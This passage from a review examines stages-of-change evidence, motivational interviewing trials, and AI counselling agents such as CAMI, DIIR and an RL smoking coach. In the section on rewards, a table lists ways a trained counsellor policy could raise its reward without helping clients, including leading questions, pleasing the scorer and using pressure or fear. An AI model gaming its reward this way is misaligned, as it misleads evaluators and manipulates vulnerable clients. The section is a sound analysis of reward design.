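The model's defenders have better evidence that readiness predicts outcomes. In *Stages of Change*, Norcross, Krebs and Prochaska (2011) pooled 39 studies of psychotherapy with 8,238 patients and found that readiness before treatment predicted how well patients did. The average effect size (*d*) was 0.46, which means a difference of 0.46 standard deviations between groups and is conventionally considered a medium effect. If half the patients were readier and half less ready, readiness would account for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. *Stages of change and psychotherapy outcomes*, a 2018 update by Krebs and colleagues, covers 76 studies and 25,917 patients and reports a similar effect size of 0.41.

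This result is consistent across disorders as different as drug use and depression, but it is better evidence that readiness matters than that people change in stages. In 27 of the 39 studies, researchers measured readiness with the University of Rhode Island Change Assessment, a 32-item questionnaire that gives a separate score for each of four stages. Sutton points out that scores for neighbouring stages rise and fall together, which would be unexpected if people were in one stage at a time. A scale running from "not ready" to "very ready" could produce the same prediction.

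Norcross and colleagues illustrate their finding with an intensive smoking programme for heart patients. Six months later, 22% of those who had started in precontemplation were not smoking, compared with 43% of those who had started in contemplation and 76% of those who had started in preparation or action. People in the action stage have already stopped smoking, so the gap is partly between people who had to quit and people who only had to avoid starting again.

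The defenders also cite evidence that people do different things at different stages, which is the basis for designing different help for each stage. A meta-analysis by Rosen (2000), summarised by Norcross and colleagues, combined 47 studies and found that people's use of the processes of change varied strongly by stage, with effect sizes of about 0.7 for processes of thought and feeling and 0.8 for behavioural ones. All 47 studies were cross-sectional, meaning that each person was questioned only once. They show that people who have quit smoking avoid ashtrays and reward themselves more than people who haven't, but these behaviours may be a result of quitting rather than a cause.

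None of this shows that matching works, because prediction and matching involve different comparisons:

- Stage predicts outcome if people in preparation do better than people in precontemplation when both get the same help.
- Matching improves outcome if people in precontemplation do better with help designed for precontemplation than with some other help.

Suppose 5% of precontemplators and 25% of people in preparation quit after reading a leaflet, and the same proportions quit after a counselling programme designed for their stage. Stage would predict quitting, but matching treatment to stage would not raise quit rates. A clinic could use stages to forecast how many patients will quit, but not to decide which treatment to give each patient.

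Norcross and colleagues also meant to test whether matching psychotherapy to the patient's stage or readiness helps, but they found no controlled studies that met their criteria.

### Trials of stage matching

There are more trials on smoking. *Systematic review of the effectiveness of stage based interventions* (2003), by Riemsma and colleagues, found 23, of which eight favoured the stage-based approach. A summary of the review, *Limited evidence for the effectiveness of stage-based intervention strategies*, gives two reasons for caution. Seven of those eight trials compared the approach with usual care, so the benefit could have come from any extra help. And 20 of the 23 trials did not specify how they had assessed people's stage, which makes it hard to know how well the help was matched to it.

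The main source since then is *Stage-based interventions for smoking cessation* (Cahill, Lancaster and Green, 2010), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. It included 41 trials with more than 33,000 participants, all followed for at least six months. Only four of the trials compared stage-based help with a standard version of the same help.

The results are risk ratios, where 1 means both versions did equally well and 1.2 means a fifth more people quit with the stage-based one. The ratio was 0.93 for self-help materials (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.39) and 1.00 for counselling (0.82 to 1.22). If 100 in every 1,000 smokers quit after standard counselling, the best estimate for the stage-based version is also 100, but anything from 82 to 122 would fit the data. Two trials of each kind are too few to rule out a small benefit or harm.

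Most of the other trials compared stage-based help with less help, and the stage-based help did better. The ratio was 1.32 for stage-based self-help against usual care or a questionnaire alone, and 1.24 for stage-based counselling against any control condition. Cahill and colleagues note that unstaged versions of the same help are known to work about as well.

One comparison does favour the defenders. In six trials, stage-based self-help systems beat standard self-help of any kind, with a ratio of 1.27 and an interval that just excludes 1. But these systems often sent people personal reports based on their answers, while standard self-help can be the same booklet for everyone. Smokers may respond to a personal letter whether or not it uses their stage. The four trials that held the format constant are better evidence about stages, and they found no advantage for stage-based self-help.

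A more recent overview, *Effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions among adults* (Hersi, Beck and colleagues, 2024), restates some of these results as extra quitters per 1,000 people and grades how far each can be trusted. Its stage-based figures come from the Cochrane review, so it adds no new trials of matching.

| Help | Compared with | Extra quitters per 1,000 (95% interval) | Certainty |
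|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-based computer programmes | Usual care | 10 (13 fewer to 41 more) | Very low |
| Stage-based reports and tailored self-help | Questionnaire only | 22 (12 to 33 more) | Very low |
| Stage-based counselling or advice | Usual care | 21 (1 fewer to 46 more) | Moderate |
| Untailored self-help by post | No materials | 10 (2 to 19 more) | High |
| Individual counselling by a specialist | Minimal contact | 40 (28 to 54 more) | Very low |

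The comparison groups differ from row to row, so readers cannot use the table to rank the kinds of help. Little was known about stage-based computer programmes, the kind closest to a counsellor agent. The estimate for them comes from two trials with 1,702 participants, one among pupils aged 13 and 14 and the other among pregnant people. Neither trial used a biochemical test to confirm that people had stopped smoking. The true effect could be a modest benefit or none. For scale, varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, produced 138 more quitters per 1,000 people than a placebo did.

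A trial in Italy gives some support to the idea that the same help can suit one stage and not another. In *The Pap smear screening as an occasion for smoking cessation*, midwives counselled women who smoked and had come for cervical screening. Counselling raised quit rates among women in preparation. Among women in precontemplation, those assigned to counselling quit significantly less often than those who got none, and the researchers suggested that a self-help booklet might be enough for women at this stage.

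If other trials found the same result, stage would matter a great deal, because counselling the wrong women would do harm. However, the result comes from one subgroup in one trial, and few precontemplators quit under any conditions, so a handful of women could account for it. The advice also conflicts with that of Cahill and colleagues, who conclude that the evidence does not support limiting encouragement to smokers who seem ready. West agrees with the reviewers on this, and so do the model's defenders, for different reasons.

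### The case for tailoring on the whole model

The model's defenders object that most trials test an oversimplified version of it. Choosing a leaflet by stage alone leaves out the rest of the model, including the pros and cons of changing, self-efficacy and the ten processes of change. They say a fair test would tailor the help to all of these measures and update it as the person changes.

The computer-generated reports that Prochaska's group developed work roughly this way. Norcross and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 87 studies of tailored programmes for health behaviours. The programmes gave people feedback on their stage of change and on other measures such as self-efficacy, by computer, post or telephone. The average effect size was 0.18, equivalent to multiplying the odds of success by 1.39. If 100 in 1,000 people would have changed anyway, about 134 would change with the tailored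 programme.

That is a worthwhile benefit from a letter. But the comparison groups got a questionnaire or minimal care, so the 34 extra successes could be due to the letter's use of stage, its use of the other measures, or getting a letter at all. To isolate the effect of stage, a trial would need to give everyone an equally personal report and use stage in only some of the reports. The argument also doesn't favour stage over the alternatives. If a client's confidence and reasons determine what help they need, an agent could respond to those directly without using stage.

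Prochaska's group also makes an argument about reach. Programmes for smokers who are ready to quit attract only that minority. The group therefore judges a programme by the share of smokers who join multiplied by the share of joiners who quit. Suppose that 5% of smokers join a quitting clinic and 30% of them succeed, so that 1.5% of all smokers quit. A programme that works for only 12% of those who join but attracts half of all smokers would lead 6% of all smokers to quit. This is a good reason to invite smokers who are not ready, but a weaker reason to put them in stages, because an unstaged programme can invite everyone too.

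Neil Weinstein and colleagues (1998) properly tested matching in an experiment on household radon, a radioactive gas. *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* used the precaution adoption process model to divide homeowners into those undecided about testing for radon and those who had decided to test but not yet done so. The researchers gave people in both groups either information about the risk or practical help with ordering a test, so some people got help meant for the other group. Risk information did relatively more to help undecided people decide, and practical help did relatively more to get the others to order. Matching can therefore work, at least for a cheap test that people need to take only once and that has no craving to overcome. It also worked with just two groups, people who had decided and people who had not.

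### What the founders of MI made of the stages

Miller and Rollnick see no need to assign clients to stages. They describe the transtheoretical model as a general account of how and why people change, whereas MI is a clinical method. The stages still helped MI spread in the 1980s, because clinicians could use them to describe clients who were not yet ready to change, and MI offered a way to work with those clients.

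The two also differ in the role they give the helper. Norcross and colleagues suggest that a therapist should be like a nurturing parent to a patient in precontemplation, a Socratic teacher in contemplation, an experienced coach in preparation and a consultant after that. An MI counsellor is supposed to be a partner throughout. A 52-year-old smoker who has just said that he feels fine may not want a counsellor who treats him as a nurturing parent would.

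MI still depends on readiness in one respect, because someone who has already decided to change is no longer ambivalent and may only need help with a plan. In a trial with patients being treated for cocaine use, Rohsenow and colleagues (2004) found signs that sessions based on MI did more for patients who began with low motivation than for those who began with high motivation. This is evidence for a rough form of matching, in which the counsellor decides whether to keep drawing out reasons for change or move on to planning. This matching does not require five stages, and the counsellor can revise the decision from one minute to the next.

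### Planning too soon

The best-known human evidence on that decision comes from the drug-use trial whose manual required a change plan from every client. In *Motivational Interviewing in Drug Abuse Services*, William Miller, Carolina Yahne and Scott Tonigan (2003) randomly assigned 208 people entering drug treatment to receive their usual treatment either alone or with a single session of MI. MI made no difference to their drug use over the following year, which surprised the researchers because earlier trials of the same idea had good results.

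Paul Amrhein and colleagues (2003) looked for an explanation in recordings of 84 of the clients. In *Client Commitment Language During Motivational Interviewing Predicts Drug Use Outcomes*, they coded what the clients said and rated how strongly they said it. "I guess I'll try" and "I swear I'm done" both express commitment, but the second is much stronger. The strength of clients' commitment statements, but not their number, predicted how many days they would stay off drugs. Statements of desire, ability, need and reasons mattered less directly, in that stronger ones were followed by stronger commitment.

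The researchers also found the third of clients whose commitment collapsed when planning began, because they tracked commitment through each session. Miller's view is that the manual rushed these clients. A later meta-analysis that he co-wrote, by Hettema and colleagues (2005), is consistent with this, since MI had larger effects in trials where the therapists did not follow a manual.

Clients in the trial who had no MI session did just as well on average, so MI may not be the reason the two-thirds stayed almost entirely off drugs. Perhaps MI helped most clients and early planning harmed the rest, and the two effects cancelled out. Or the session may have affected nobody, and the recordings may only have shown which clients were going to struggle. Telling these explanations apart would take a trial that randomly assigned some hesitant clients to make a plan and let others stop short of one.

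Stage inference would probably have missed the clients whose commitment was about to collapse, because all the clients had just entered treatment and most staging questions would have placed them in preparation or action. An agent that only counts change talk could miss them too, because it would count "I guess I'll try" and "I swear I'm done" equally.

### How well MI works for smokers

A counsellor agent that copied human MI perfectly would still be limited by what MI can do, and MI's effect on smoking is uncertain. The Cochrane review *Motivational interviewing for smoking cessation* (Lindson and colleagues, 2019) pooled 37 trials with more than 15,000 participants. The risk ratio was 0.84 (interval 0.63 to 1.12) for MI compared with no treatment, 1.07 (0.85 to 1.36) for MI added to other help, and 1.24 (0.91 to 1.69) for MI in place of other help. All three intervals include 1, so the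 trials could not establish whether MI helps people stop smoking. The only clear difference was that more intensive MI did better than shorter MI, with a ratio of 1.23 (1.11 to 1.37).

Hersi and colleagues report a more favourable result from a single trial, in which motivational counselling by telephone produced 60 extra quitters per 1,000 (interval 4 to 190). They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. The counselled smokers had three fifteen-minute calls and the comparison group had one five-minute call, so the benefit may have come from the style of the conversation or from the extra forty minutes of attention.

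## Choosing the counsellor's next move from the stage

Once an agent has inferred a client's stage, it still has to use that stage to choose a reply. Early programs used handwritten rules, while newer ones leave most of the choice to a language model. Tests of CAMI, which infers a stage before each reply, suggest that the stage adds very little. Other systems work without stages, using rules learned from experts, a record of what the client has said, or written conditions for each move.

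### Rules written by hand

The computer-generated reports from Prochaska and Velicer's group were an early example of using a client's stage to choose what to say. The program selected the text only once per questionnaire, so a smoker who felt differently about quitting the next day got nothing new until the following questionnaire.

A conversation needs a new choice at every turn. Schulman, Bickmore and Sidner (2011), in *An Intelligent Conversational Agent for Promoting Long-term Health Behavior Change*, built an animated counsellor for people in precontemplation and contemplation. Their program described each client statement by three features:

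- whether it was change talk or resistance
- whether it concerned life as it is, life after a change, confidence or plans
- its subject, such as health or stress

The counsellor had five moves: an open question, a request to say more, a reflection, an acknowledgement that something matters to the client, and a summary. Every line it could say had preconditions. For example, if a client had just named stress as a drawback of not exercising, one rule allowed the reflection "You sometimes feel like you have too much stress."

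The researchers wrote more than 400 of these templates for exercise and another 600 for eating fruit and vegetables. They reused the rules for choosing the next kind of move almost unchanged, so the second subject took a tenth of the time. Clients chose their replies from a menu, and each option already had its features attached. The program therefore never misread a reply, but clients could say only what the researchers had anticipated.

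Seventeen people tried the program. Each had three conversations in one sitting, pretending that a day had passed between them. An outside MI expert rated a sample of the conversations, which averaged 5 to 6 out of 7 for empathy and for keeping to the spirit of MI. The test was too small and too short to show whether anyone exercised more. The design is still instructive because it used the stage only to define whom the program was for, and chose each reply based on the client's last statement.

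Prewritten replies work better as questions than as reflections. In *Designing a Chatbot for a Brief Motivational Interview on Stress Management*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2019) scripted a session for a text chatbot. The 30 graduate students who tried it liked its questions but not its reflections, according to *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections*, which describes a later chatbot for smokers. A good question can often be written in advance, but a reflection has to fit what the client just said. Even approximating that fit with prewritten replies takes a lot of writing, as TAMI's 385 combinations of topic and leaning show. A language model can write a reflection on the spot, but it still needs a way to decide when to use one.

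### How CAMI builds a reply

CAMI goes through five steps for each reply, most of them a separate prompt to a language model:

1. **Stage.** The model reads the conversation and the definitions of precontemplation, contemplation and preparation, reasons step by step, and names one. If the conversation leaves the stage unclear, CAMI assumes precontemplation.
2. **Topic.** The model decides which possible reason for changing to explore next.
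3. **Moves.** From a list of MI moves with definitions, the model picks one or two that suit the stage, the topic and the conversation.
4. **Candidates.** If it picked two moves, the model writes three replies, one for each move alone and one that combines them.
5. **Selection.** The model chooses the candidate that best fits the conversation and the principles of MI.

CAMI defines the stages without time limits. A client is in preparation if they are ready to act and are considering what steps to take. Dennis, the invented bus driver who has decided to quit in May, might well meet this definition, although the usual staging questions put him in precontemplation.

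The stage should matter most in the third step, yet CAMI has no table linking stages to moves. Yang and colleagues describe broad aims for each stage, such as building trust in precontemplation and providing information in preparation. But the prompt for choosing moves simply includes the stage and an instruction to pick suitable moves, so the choice of what suits a contemplator is left to the model. This makes the policy flexible but hard to inspect. Readers could check and correct Schulman's rules one at a time, but they have to infer CAMI's from its behaviour.

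The topic search is more explicit. Yang and colleagues began with 28 specific topics from AnnoMI sessions, grouped them using Wikipedia's categories, and had GPT-4o suggest more. The resulting tree has five broad topics (health, economy, relationships, law and education), which divide into 14 narrower topics and then 59 specific ones. Each topic is named after a Wikipedia article, which keeps the labels consistent.

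At first CAMI explores only the broad topics. After each message, the model estimates how likely each one is to contain the client's real motive. This phase ends when one topic passes 40%, or after six turns, and CAMI continues with the likeliest topic. From then on it has three ways to move through the tree:

- It steps into a narrower topic if the client responds well.
- It switches to a neighbouring topic if the client seems interested in the general area but not in this part of it.
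- It steps out to the broader topic if the client seems interested in neither.

Suppose Dennis keeps mentioning his daughter, and the model puts relationships at 45%. CAMI would choose relationships and might then move to the narrower topic of parenting. If Dennis said his daughter is grown up and can look after herself, CAMI could switch to another part of family life and perhaps get to the topic of the grandson he wants to carry upstairs. In a sample session that Yang and colleagues published, CAMI moved from relationships to parenting at the seventh turn, and to the bond between father and child at the ninth.

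CAMI is slow because a single reply can need eight calls to a language model: one for the stage, two for the topic, one for the moves, three for the candidates and one for the selection. It averaged more than 28 seconds per reply when Zeng and Nakano (2025) ran it in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*. They left it out of their study with live users because of this delay and because it must be given the client's goal in advance.

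### What the stage adds to CAMI

Yang and colleagues tested CAMI on 38 simulated clients, with profiles drawn from high-quality AnnoMI sessions in which a human counsellor had succeeded in motivating the client. They also tested versions with parts of CAMI removed, to see what each part contributed, and ran every version with two underlying models. Each version talked to each client five times, for a total of 190 sessions. A session could last up to 50 turns and counted as a success if the client was more motivated to change by the end.

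| Version | Infers the stage | Searches topics | Success with GPT-4o | Success with Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt describing MI | No | No | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Chooses moves before replying | No | No | 37.9% | 42.1% |
| The same, with the stage | Yes | No | 38.4% | 42.6% |
| Full CAMI | Yes | Yes | 53.1% | 51.1% |

Adding stage inference produced one more success in 190 sessions with each model, raising the success rate by half a percentage point. Successes rose from 72 to 73 with GPT-4o and from 80 to 81 with Llama. With GPT-4o the extra success came from a client whose motive concerned education, and with Llama from one whose motive concerned money. The success rates for all other kinds of motive stayed the same. A success rate from 190 sessions has a standard error of about three and a half points, so these results are what one would expect if the stage made no difference.

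Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that the ability to infer the client's state "significantly improves its performance". Their best support is the scores for counselling quality, which GPT-4o assigned. With stage inference, all four quality ratings rose for both underlying models, but never by more than 0.1 on a five-point scale. The agent based on GPT-4o also went from 0.29 to 0.37 reflections per question. Inferring the stage may therefore make the agent sound slightly more like an MI counsellor, but it did not motivate more clients.

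One possible explanation is that the stage gives the language model no new information. CAMI infers the stage from the same conversation the model reads when it chooses moves and writes replies. A model that can label a client as hesitant can probably also respond to the hesitation without the label. The stage would be more useful if it came from another source, such as a questionnaire or an earlier session.

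The topic search made a much larger difference, adding 28 successes with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Fifteen of the 28 were with clients whose motives concerned relationships, seven with clients motivated by money, and only three with clients motivated by health, although health accounted for more than half of all sessions. Without the search, the agents kept returning to health and missed clients with other reasons to change. However, these simulated clients begin to consider changing only when the counsellor mentions their stored motive, so the test strongly favours an agent that searches for motives.

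The ablation also lacks a version that searches topics without inferring the stage. CAMI's topic search is meant mainly for clients in precontemplation, so inferring the stage might help the agent decide when to search. That fourth version could have tested this. If it had performed as well as the full system, developers could remove stage inference and make each reply faster.

Three human raters also preferred CAMI, but all were co-authors of the paper. Two had counselling credentials and one was a student with peer-support experience. They rated sessions with five clients and gave CAMI an average of 3.68 out of 5 for cultivating change talk, compared with 2.74 for the version with neither stages nor topics. Good human counsellors scored 4.06 and poor ones 1.68. Because the raters had a stake in CAMI, their scores are weak evidence for the agent. They also did not rate the version with stages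 alone, so the scores cannot show whether stage inference helped.

They did criticise CAMI for asking too many questions and for repeatedly reflecting the positive side of the client's habit. With GPT-4o, CAMI made 0.56 reflections per question, while human counsellors in the high-quality sessions made 1.28.

Zeng and Nakano's results for CAMI were worse. In 12 simulated sessions, their human annotators classed 18.3% of its sentences as persuading or confronting the client, which MI counsellors try to avoid. Yang and colleagues had found that, of the replies they could class as consistent or inconsistent with MI, 96.6% were consistent. But they used an automatic classifier that was right about 73% of the time, so some of the gap probably comes from how the two groups labelled the replies. Twelve sessions is a small sample, but Zeng and Nakano's result gives reason to doubt that choosing a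 move from an approved list ensures a reply consistent with MI.

### Learning the choice from experts

An agent can also learn from skilled counsellors when to use a move. *Few-shot Dialogue Strategy Learning for Motivational Interviewing via Inductive Reasoning* (Xie, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) presents DIIR, which extracts rules in plain English from just five expert sessions. A typical rule is to ask open questions when the client is hesitant about change.

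DIIR learns a rule from each expert reply by trial and error. One language model writes a reply to the client, at first without a rule. Another compares it with the expert's. If the two differ, a third model revises the rule, and the process repeats until the replies match or the attempts run out. DIIR then stores the rule with a description of the situation. During a new conversation, it describes the current situation, retrieves the ten most similar stored situations, and has a language model pick the rule that fits best.

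These rules can account for readiness without assigning a stage. A reader can check whether a client is "hesitant about change" from their last few messages, and a rule can combine this condition with other details, such as a failed attempt to quit. But DIIR keeps a rule because it reproduces what the expert said, without checking whether the expert's reply helped the client. If an expert habitually asked for a quit date too early, DIIR would learn to do the same.

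In tests on other AnnoMI sessions, DIIR gave less unwanted advice and used more active listening than agents given only examples of expert dialogue. It also exaggerated some expert habits. With GPT-3.5, it produced 115 complex reflections for every simple one, whereas the experts produced 2.3. Crowd workers preferred DIIR's replies to those of all three example-based agents when the agents used GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4, DIIR clearly beat only the agent given randomly chosen examples. Explicit rules may matter less as models get better at learning from examples, although this comparison used just ten dialogues.

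Zeng and Nakano's system also learns from five expert sessions, but it records far more about the client. It fills in "frames", which are short forms about the client's goals, problems, past experiences and plans. The frame for a problem has spaces for the harm it causes and the client's reasons for dealing with it. After each message, a language model updates the frames. It then chooses the type of reply, the frames to refer to, and any empty space to ask about, guided by what experts did in the five most similar situations.

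For Dennis, such a system might record smoking as the problem and breathlessness on the depot stairs as its harm, and leave plans blank. CAMI would reduce the same facts to "contemplation". The frames show what a counsellor could usefully ask next, while the stage indicates only roughly how ready he is. The system can also ask Dennis about his goal, whereas CAMI has to know it beforehand.

### Committing to a move before writing

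CAMI, DIIR and the frame-based system all choose a move before they write the reply. *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* tested this idea in isolation, using a method that CAMI's researchers call Chain-of-Strategy. One prompt asks a language model for the next MI move, and a second asks it to write a reply that follows that move. Six MI experts judged these replies closer to MI principles than replies from a single prompt.

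The language models were poor at predicting which move the human counsellor had made. GPT-4 was right 50% of the time on AnnoMI and 34% on a second dataset that gave each reply several more specific labels. Extra training raised a newer model's accuracy to 64% and 47%. Yet the experts rated GPT-4's choices as fitting the conversation better than the counsellors' own. Several moves can be reasonable at the same point, so agreement with one counsellor is a poor measure of a policy for choosing moves. The same problem affects any attempt to show that a stage calls for one particular move.

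Zeng and Nakano tested the effect of choosing a strategy before replying. In their study, 192 people each sent at least 20 messages to one of four systems. Annotators found that the full system never persuaded or confronted. A version that kept the frames but did not choose a strategy before replying persuaded or confronted in 13.7% of its sentences, compared with 5.8% for DIIR and 9.8% for a model that had only seen example dialogues. Detailed information about the client was evidently not enough to produce an MI-like reply. However, this version also lacked the full system's examples of what experts did, which may account for some of the difference.

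Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *Move by Move*. They defined ten moves used in psychotherapy and gave three recent language models transcripts of real sessions, mostly cognitive and behavioural therapy, to continue one turn at a time. When the models chose their own moves, they asked for information in 64% of their turns, compared with 27% for the human therapists. Some of this questioning may come from the instructions, which allowed only one thing per turn and described a question alone as a valid turn.

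The researchers then supplied the same descriptions of the moves in two ways. Putting them in the prompt only slightly reduced the average gap between the models' and the therapists' use of the moves, from 7.8 percentage points to 7.3. Making each move a tool, which a model had to call before it could reply, reduced the gap to 4.2 points. Calling a tool also returned brief instructions on how to carry out the move, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, a developer who wants an agent to follow a policy should probably build the choice into the system rather than describe it in a long prompt.

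Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can behave more like a therapist without helping clients more. The therapists in their study were mostly not practising MI, and the right mix of moves for an ambivalent smoker could be quite different from theirs.

### What clients like

Moves that experts approve of can disappoint clients. The Chain-of-Strategy study also asked 55 laypeople to rate replies. They found GPT-4's ordinary replies more empathetic than those that followed a chosen MI move, but for an older open model they found the replies that followed a chosen move more empathetic.

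In one example, a client who smoked five cigarettes a day said it was going well. GPT-4's ordinary reply praised him and told him to "keep doing what works best for you". The reply based on a chosen move also praised him, then asked whether he would like to change anything. The experts preferred this second reply, while the laypeople preferred the first, which is kinder in tone but gives a smoker no reason to consider quitting.

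Zeng and Nakano found a similar conflict among people discussing their own concerns. Participants felt most motivated after talking to the system that had seen only example dialogues, which also gave the most advice. About 80% of the change talk in those conversations came in response to advice, compared with 1% to 3% for the frame-based system, which was close to the figure for professional counsellors. Participants discussing their diet produced about twice as much change talk with the frame-based system as with the example-only system, but those free to choose any subject produced the same amount with both.

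Zeng and Nakano interpret the preference for advice as a sign of overreliance on AI. That may be right, since agreeing with a suggestion takes less thought than coming up with one. But some participants may have needed information, and a system that answers every request with another question can be frustrating. One of the researchers' sample conversations shows their system repeating replies that did not match the user's request. The study lasted a single session, so it cannot show whether advice or questions led to more change.

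### When a move should wait

Most of these systems specify when to use a move, but the manual by Baldo and colleagues also lists contraindications for each one. It rules out planning specific actions while a client is ambivalent or not ready to commit. Under the manual, the therapist should first strengthen the client's motivation, a move labelled "support change".

This rule covers the invented agent's mistake of asking Dennis which day next week he would quit. It needs only two categories, ready to plan and not ready, and leaves the therapist free to choose among several other moves until the client is ready. It would still fail if the agent misjudged Dennis's readiness.

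It may also be hard to check whether an agent has followed the rule. When five licensed psychologists labelled transcripts using the manual, their agreement on "support change" was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was the lowest for any move, compared with 0.59 for planning and 0.71 for asking for information. "Support change" was rare in the transcripts, which tends to lower the score, but it is also the move most central to MI. If psychologists seldom agree on when a therapist is doing it, an automatic check on an agent will not be very reliable either.

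### Acting on an uncertain stage

An agent can allow for doubt about a client's readiness by weighing the benefit of each move if its guess is right against the harm if the guess is wrong. In an invented example, Dennis returns a week later and mentions that he has looked up the price of nicotine patches. The agent estimates a 55% chance that he is in preparation and a 45% chance that he is still in contemplation. Suppose planning is worth +2 if he is ready and −3 if he is not, while a reflection is worth +0.5 either way.

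| Move | If in preparation (55%) | If in contemplation (45%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start planning | +2 | −3 | −0.25 |
| Reflect | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The average for planning is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, so planning is expected to do slight harm. An agent that acted on the most likely stage would still start planning. If it compared the averages instead, it would reflect, perhaps by saying that Dennis has begun to think about what quitting would take.

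If *p* is the probability that Dennis is in preparation, planning has an expected value of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3. A reflection is worth 0.5, so with these values the agent should raise a plan only when *p* is above 0.7.

The agent could also ask Dennis a question such as "Would it help to talk about how you might do it, or is it too soon for that?" If his answer revealed his stage for certain, the agent could plan when he was ready and reflect when he was not. The average value would then be 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 1.325, which is 0.825 more than reflecting straight away. The question is worth asking unless it reduces the value by more than 0.825, for instance by making Dennis feel hurried.

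CAMI cannot make this comparison because it passes on a single stage without a probability. PUMA keeps a probability for each stage, but the calculation also needs values for the benefit of a well-timed plan and the harm of a premature one, which nobody has measured. If the harm of a premature plan were set at 1 instead of 3, planning would average 0.65 and the agent should go ahead at 55%. In the drug-use trial, some clients' commitment collapsed during planning, which suggests that the harm can be serious, but the trial doesn't provide a value for it.

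## Training the policy with rewards

The choice between planning and reflecting with Dennis was based on invented values and took only his next message into account. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, can in principle estimate such values from data and account for later messages too. The best test on real smokers found at most small gains. Researchers who train language-model counsellors this way have mostly rewarded the counsellor's style and have not measured whether clients change.

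### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The **state** *s* is what the agent knows about the client, such as an inferred stage, a few ratings or the whole conversation so far.
- The **action** *a* is the counsellor move, or the exact wording of the reply.
- The **transition probability** *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that a client in state *s* will be in state *s′* after the move *a*.
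- The **reward** *r* is a number that scores the result.
- The **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

A policy picks a move for each state, and the best policy has the highest expected discounted reward, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on. The value of a single move therefore includes what it makes possible later:

value of *a* in *s* = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the best move in the next state

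Suppose Dennis is in contemplation and the conversation has two turns left. Giving advice earns 0.4 at once, because he politely agrees, but leaves only a 10% chance that he will be ready to plan on the last turn. A reflection earns 0.1 and leaves a 40% chance. If the last turn is worth 2 when he is ready and 0.5 when he is not, then with γ at 0.85:

- Advice: 0.4 + 0.85 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95
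- Reflection: 0.1 + 0.85 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 1.04

Reflection scores slightly higher than advice. If γ were 0.5, advice would score 0.73 and reflection 0.65, so a policy that discounts future rewards more heavily would give the advice.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's move. If the state records only the client's stage of change, this means assuming that all contemplators respond alike, whether they have failed to quit six times or never tried. A more detailed state makes the assumption more plausible but requires more data, because the agent has to learn the effect of every move in every state. The agent also has to try moves that may turn out badly, which is hard to justify when a client is in distress.

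### What to reward

The reward determines what the policy learns, and each of the obvious candidates can rise without the client being any better off.

| Reward | What it favours | How a policy could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to an expert's reply | Sounding like a skilled counsellor | Copy the expert's habits, including mistakes |
| MITI score | Good MI technique | Produce reflections that please the scorer |
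| Change talk | Clients who argue for change | Ask leading questions and avoid the client's doubts |
| Readiness gained | Higher ratings or a later stage | Press the client for a higher number |
| Later behaviour | Clients who actually change | Use pressure or fear, if they work |

A reward for imitation can have several levels. *Refine and Imitate* (2020), a study of persuasive dialogue, gave the highest reward to the human's actual reply, a medium reward to any reply containing a persuasion strategy, and the lowest to repetitive or inconsistent replies. This method needed no simulated listener, but the medium reward went to any attempt at persuasion, whether or not it would have worked.

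Change talk is closer to MI's purpose. But Zeng and Nakano found that clients readily produce it in response to advice, so a policy rewarded for it could learn to give suggestions that are easy to agree with. A reward for readiness would have a different bias, since a client who starts at nine out of ten can gain only one point, however good the conversation.

The client's later behaviour is the outcome that matters, but it is a poor training signal. It arrives months after the conversation, and credit for a single result has to be divided among dozens of replies. It is also so noisy that, by the usual statistical standards, showing that one policy raises the quit rate from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 smokers in each group. A learning program may need to compare thousands of policies. Researchers therefore use rewards they can collect sooner.

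### Learning from real smokers

Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022), in *Addressing people’s current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, tested reinforcement learning with a text-based coach called Sam. They recruited only daily smokers who were in contemplation or preparation, but did not use the stage to guide Sam's choices. In each of five sessions, Sam suggested a new preparatory activity, such as listing and ranking reasons to quit. To persuade the smoker to do it, Sam could cite experts, appeal to the smoker's commitment to quitting, mention what similar people thought, or ask for an if-then plan. Sam could also suggest the activity without any persuasion.

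Sam used some MI techniques, including praise and empathy, but also cited experts, which is closer to the persuasion that MI counsellors avoid. The study is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning than about MI.

At the next session, smokers rated the effort they had put into the activity from 0 to 10. The reward was this rating, rescaled so that average effort scored zero. The state came from their answers to questions about capability, opportunity and motivation, such as whether they thought they could do the activity. The researchers reduced each answer to above or below average and kept the three most informative questions, which gave eight possible states.

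Sam chose at random in the first two sessions. The researchers then trained four policies on 516 observations from those sessions and randomly assigned each smoker to one policy.

| Sam chose the persuasion type with | Average effort at first report | Average effort at last report |
|---|---|---|
| The best average result for everyone | 5.55 | 5.59 |
| The best average result in the smoker's state | 5.54 | 5.46 |
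| The best long-run value in the smoker's state | 5.48 | 5.88 |
| The same, with more weight on data from similar people | 5.45 | 5.11 |

The simplest policy always appealed to commitment. The policy that looked ahead scored 0.29 points higher, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The largest rise within any group was 0.40 points, an effect size of 0.14. In the main analysis, the probability that more complex policies raised effort more than simpler ones was only 39%.

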